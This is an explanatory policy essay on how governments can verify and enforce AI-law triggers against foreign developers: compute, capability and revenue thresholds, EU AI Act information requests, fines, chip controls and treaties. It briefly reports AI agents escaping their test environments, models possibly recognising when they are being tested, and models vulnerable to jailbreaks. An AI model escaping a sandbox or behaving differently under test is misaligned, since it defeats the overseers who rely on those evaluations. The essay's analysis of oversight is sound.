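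To verify how much compute a training run used, a regulator would need one of the less mature methods. One is to have chips count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already does this, but its counters are meant for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Another is proof of training, in which the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training and checks that it produces the next saved copy. Nobody has made proof of training work securely at the scale of a frontier model.

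Ansari cites an estimate that counting hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have it. A programme that began in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2035. Ansari warns governments not to pass laws that assume such hardware already exists. Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs a company more than complying and a government that tampers with its chips leaves traces for inspectors to find.

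Open-weight models make half of the compute calculation easy. Anyone can download the file and count the parameters, but the number of training tokens isn't in it. Meta reported 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. If it had falsely reported 4 trillion, the formula would have given

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The reported compute is just below the EU's threshold, and nobody could have disproved it from the file alone. Comparing it with the model's test results, as Erben and colleagues suggest, might have raised suspicion but couldn't have distinguished a lie from real efficiency.

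### Testing a model from another country

Outsiders can check capability more directly than the other triggers, as long as they have access to the model. A foreign official can open a paid account and run tests the same day. But the safeguards on the public version will block many questions about weapons and hacking, so the tests will show only what customers can get the model to do, which can be less than its full capabilities.

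To elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly, testers need a version they can retrain and run without safeguards. They also need access to the model's hidden reasoning, which may show whether it distinguished the test from ordinary use, and proof that the version they received is the one the developer sells. For a closed model, only the developer can provide all of this.

A foreign regulator working alone through an ordinary account can show that a closed model is above a capability threshold, but not that it is below one. The developer can hardly deny a capability if the regulator gets a high score, but a low score may only reflect the model's safeguards.

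Anyone can run an open-weight model with any settings, so the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the center found them much more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and jailbreaking, in which outsiders take control of a model or get around its safeguards. California's compute threshold would not have covered DeepSeek's models.

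Two institutes can get different results from the same model, because prompts, test software and the treatment of cheating all affect the score. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. It also discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. A failed test suggests safety only if the testers drew out the model's full abilities, which a foreign tester with a paid account can't do. Righetti proposes tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon. Few countries could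 run such a trial, so the others would have to rely on its results.

National institutes have started to test models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes held a joint trial on Llama 3.1 405B, which covered general knowledge, hallucination and multilingual performance. That autumn the American and British institutes also tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. These exercises are evidence that institutes can share methods and work on the same model, but only weak evidence that they would agree on a legal classification, since neither had a pass mark with consequences. Access was also easy, because Llama was already public and Anthropic had agreed to the Claude tests.

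### Foreign accounts and local users

A revenue trigger is easy to check when the developer has to publish audited accounts. Anthropic's IPO filing showed that its 2025 revenue was about half its year-end run rate. Before the filing, a foreign regulator would have had to rely mostly on the company's own statements. A privately owned developer can keep its accounts secret in many countries, and the tax authority that has them usually can't share them with a foreign AI regulator.

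State-backed laboratories are even harder to assess because they may have little revenue and keep their accounts secret. A foreign regulator could estimate a laboratory's spending from its staff, buildings and known chip purchases. The estimate might distinguish a laboratory that spends $2 billion from one that spends $20 million, but not show whether a laboratory near a $1 billion threshold has crossed it.

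Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies could structure their operations to stay below SB 53's $500 million revenue line. The law's affiliate rule is meant to prevent this, but it depends on knowing who controls each company. A California official can investigate the owners of an American company much more easily than those of a holding company in a country that keeps its ownership register secret.

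A government can sometimes get access to foreign companies' accounts by threatening to close its market to them. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China didn't let American inspectors examine their auditors' work. China gave the inspectors access two years later. The threat worked because those companies wanted American investors, so it would have no effect on an AI laboratory that raised all its money at home.

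A regulator can check revenue earned in its own country more easily than worldwide revenue. Foreign companies that sell digital services to European consumers owe value-added tax in Europe, so tax authorities there already have figures for those sales. A threshold based on local sales would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would miss a developer that sold little in Europe and spent heavily on research elsewhere.

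The number of local users is the figure a foreign regulator can most easily check for itself, because the users live in its territory. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot is below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, about 10% of the EU's population. The Commission could survey 2,000 randomly chosen residents. If 10% said they had used the service that month, the margin of error would be

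1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

That corresponds to between 39 and 51 million people. The survey couldn't determine whether a company near the threshold had crossed it, but it would easily detect a company that claimed 20 million users and had 60 million.

The method fails for an open-weight model built into other companies' products, because people don't know which model they are using. Private copies leave no record. Ansari adds that people can remove or forge the information that identifies where a copy came from, so officials who find a company using a model may be unable to prove whose it is.

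### Fines, markets and chips

When a developer refuses to cooperate, a regulator can threaten its sales. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, on its 2025 revenue, the maximum would be

0.03 × $4.585 billion ≈ $138 million

Josh You estimates that the company spent more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would equal less than a day and a half of that spending. Losing access to a market of 450 million people would hurt the company far more. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $100 million, 3% would be only $3 million, so the €15 million maximum would apply instead, which would be a severe penalty if regulators could collect it.

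Export controls reach developers that sell nothing in the country imposing them, because they restrict what developers can buy, but few governments can use them. The United States controls the sale of advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to manufacture those chips. Ansari cites an assessment that the American chip controls have mostly succeeded, although some chips reach restricted buyers through third countries.

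Chip controls are strongest against the largest training runs. DeepSeek reported about 2.9 million chip-hours for V3 and R1 together. A cluster of 2,000 chips would need

2,900,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1,450 hours, or about 60 days

A government may be able to stop a rival from building a cluster of 200,000 chips, but stopping it from getting 2,000 is much harder, and a small distilled model needs even fewer.

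Cloud companies can also cut off a customer. Ansari rates this as currently deployable because they already suspend accounts for other reasons. However, the customer can move to a provider in another country or buy its own chips. A government could in principle require chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Countries that import chips would object to a foreign government being able to switch off their data centres, and Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering.

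### The EU's first information requests

The EU is the best test of these powers so far because most of the leading developers it regulates are foreign. Its powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026. According to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026), the AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

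Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can start with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answer is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 92 allows it to ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. A foreign tester with only a paid account lacks access beyond the ordinary interface.

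The Commission sent its first requests within a month. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it has direct knowledge of the requests but also an interest in how companies see them.

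Mondaq describes requests for information about general-purpose models as legally binding, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". It says that under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but it risks a fine if it answers falsely.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but cash.ch's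 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives more than 30 as the total, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

The safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how outsiders should carry out these evaluations. If developers follow it, the results will be easier to compare, but developers will still choose and pay the testers unless the Commission intervenes.

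The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself rather than rely on developers' statements alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this but wouldn't say which versions of their models were available in the EU. The version matters because testing the European one might reveal little about a more capable one that the company sells only in the United States or uses internally.

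On September 11, after AI agents had escaped their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

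Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face under the AI Act, whereas California, where OpenAI is headquartered, said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A foreign regulator thus received a legal notification that OpenAI didn't owe its home state, because the two laws define an incident differently.

By early December, no provider appeared to have publicly refused a request or challenged one in court, and the Commission had announced no fines or model restrictions under its new powers. Four months is too short a period to judge those powers. Companies that want to keep European customers have good reason to answer questions. Enforcement will be harder if the Commission demands access to an unreleased model or orders changes that its developer opposes.

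The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it will fine foreign companies, but slowly. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it has supervised large platforms since April 2023 and preliminarily found violations in 20 cases. It has fined three companies, all with parent companies outside the EU: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Some investigations have run for years, partly because the Commission wants its decisions to survive in court. It also closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised changes, so its influence extends beyond the fines.

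An AI model could be several generations old by the time an investigation of that length ended. For frontier models, requests for information and temporary restrictions are therefore likely to matter more than final fines.

### A developer with no business in Europe

If a foreign laboratory publishes an open-weight model that is very good at hacking, the European Commission can download the model, test it without any safeguards and designate it as having systemic risk. The Commission would have better evidence than it would about a closed American model, but much less power over the developer if the laboratory has no European office, customers or bank account.

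The Commission could send the laboratory a request for information and fine it for ignoring the request. Courts in most countries won't collect another government's regulatory fines, so the laboratory could probably leave the fine unpaid. Foreign providers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, and Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects them to have done so. But a company that doesn't care about the European market has little reason to appoint one.

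Officials would have to turn to companies within their reach. They could press hosting sites to remove the file and stop European cloud companies from offering the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider, so the Commission can regulate that company. These measures don't affect a criminal who has already saved a copy, or one who attacks a European hospital from abroad.

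The Commission can't download a closed model that the developer offers only outside Europe, and ordering its withdrawal from the EU market would be pointless because it was never offered there. The EU could ask the developer's home government for help, or get its own allies to restrict chip sales. Otherwise it would have to rely on better defences for the hospitals, banks and power grids that the model might attack.

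A country's power to enforce an AI law depends more on how much the developer needs from that country than on which trigger the law uses. Compute thresholds, capability tests and revenue thresholds are equally hard to enforce against a company that needs nothing from the country.

### Why treaty proposals still count compute

An international agreement could reach such a developer through its own government. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for such agreements and found that most use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The thresholds range from 10^21 operations, in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory could train models, or a ceiling above which nobody could. One such ceiling, 2.5 × 10^25, is lower than the compute Meta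 used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

A compute total is available before training, when there are no test results yet. Belfield (2024) adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a model may do harm or be stolen before governments know what it can do. Compute also needs chips and electricity, which other countries can partly observe, and a few companies control much of the chip supply. Belfield notes that many steps in that supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods under nuclear export controls.

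Inspecting data centres or counting chips reveals far fewer secrets than checking capability tests, which matters when governments mistrust each other. To check a rival's capability test, a country would need access to the rival's best model, which might have military uses. Governments might agree to count each other's chips even if they would never exchange their most advanced models.

Several of these plans give capability tests a supporting role. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them to lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient, and want a large safety margin while the tests remain imprecise. A country can run the tests on its own models or on published ones without seeing a rival's secrets, which makes the approach attractive. But the country with the most efficient training method would have to reveal its advantage before the others knew that the threshold should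 fall, and it would have a strong incentive not to.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models trained above a compute threshold and of their developers' security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the audits showed an unacceptable risk.

Critics can reply that an accurately measured number is of little use once dangerous models fall below it. A treaty could set a very low threshold to catch them, but then the number would no longer be easy to check. On a single Nvidia A100 at peak speed, the lowest proposed threshold takes

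10^21 ÷ (312 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days

One server with eight of these chips would finish a training run of 10^21 operations in about nine days, even at half that speed, and satellites can't detect one server in an office building. A treaty threshold of 10^26 operations applies to training runs that are visible, but it exempts many dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 10^21 would cover those models, but nobody could find the training runs.

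Belfield's proposals depend on progress continuing to come largely from more compute. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or advances in spreading training over many sites, would weaken the case for the proposals. Efficient models and distillation have since weakened that case but not destroyed it. The largest data centres can still produce something new and can run thousands of copies of an efficient model at once. A treaty limiting these data centres would address both dangers and leave small models to other measures.

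Any country can run capability tests on published models itself, so a treaty could add a duty to act on the results. No trigger that governments now have would catch a small secret model, because regulators can't count the compute or test the capabilities of a model they don't know exists.

### When two countries classify a model differently

It is already normal for jurisdictions to classify the same model differently. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California. This causes few problems for a coverage trigger, since the developer can follow each jurisdiction's rules there. Brookings expects that companies won't keep separate safety practices for different American states, so the strictest state law may set the standard for the others. The same could happen between countries when the duty is to write a safety plan or run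 a test.

A ban doesn't spread in this way. If the EU banned a model and the United States allowed it, the developer would keep selling it to Americans. Europeans would lose the model's benefits but could still be attacked with it. Governments might then hesitate to restrict models, or might classify new ones leniently to attract developers.

Two governments could also give a developer conflicting orders. The United States showed in June 2026 that it could restrict foreign access to particular models. If it did so while the Commission was demanding access to the same model for an evaluation, the developer could break American law by complying with the Commission and risk a European fine by refusing. Only the two governments could resolve that conflict.

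Countries could avoid some of these conflicts by recognising each other's tests or designations. A country that recognises a test accepts another institute's measurement but applies its own pass mark, which saves money and leaves it free to decide how much risk to accept. A country that recognises a designation accepts the verdict too. Belfield's plan goes further by having an international agency certify whole national systems. Countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

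Chance alone will produce some disagreements. Suppose two institutes each give a model 100 tasks, drawn separately from the same large set, and the pass mark is 50%. The model's true success rate is 55%, so each institute has about a 13% chance of scoring it below the mark. The chance that exactly one of them does so is

2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 23%

In almost a quarter of such cases, the model would be covered in one country and exempt in the other, even though both institutes had tested it correctly. Combining the results into one 200-task test would give both countries the same answer and a smaller error.

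Recognition could also work in one direction only. A country could accept a foreign finding that a model is above a threshold but still run its own tests before accepting that a model is below it. This suits capability tests, which can show that a model has a capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. But a government could abuse the arrangement by designating a rival's model to keep it out of other markets, so recognition should depend on the institute sharing enough detail for others to repeat the test. The NSA's designations couldn't qualify while its process remains classified, and a European official would have to accept them on trust or ignore them.
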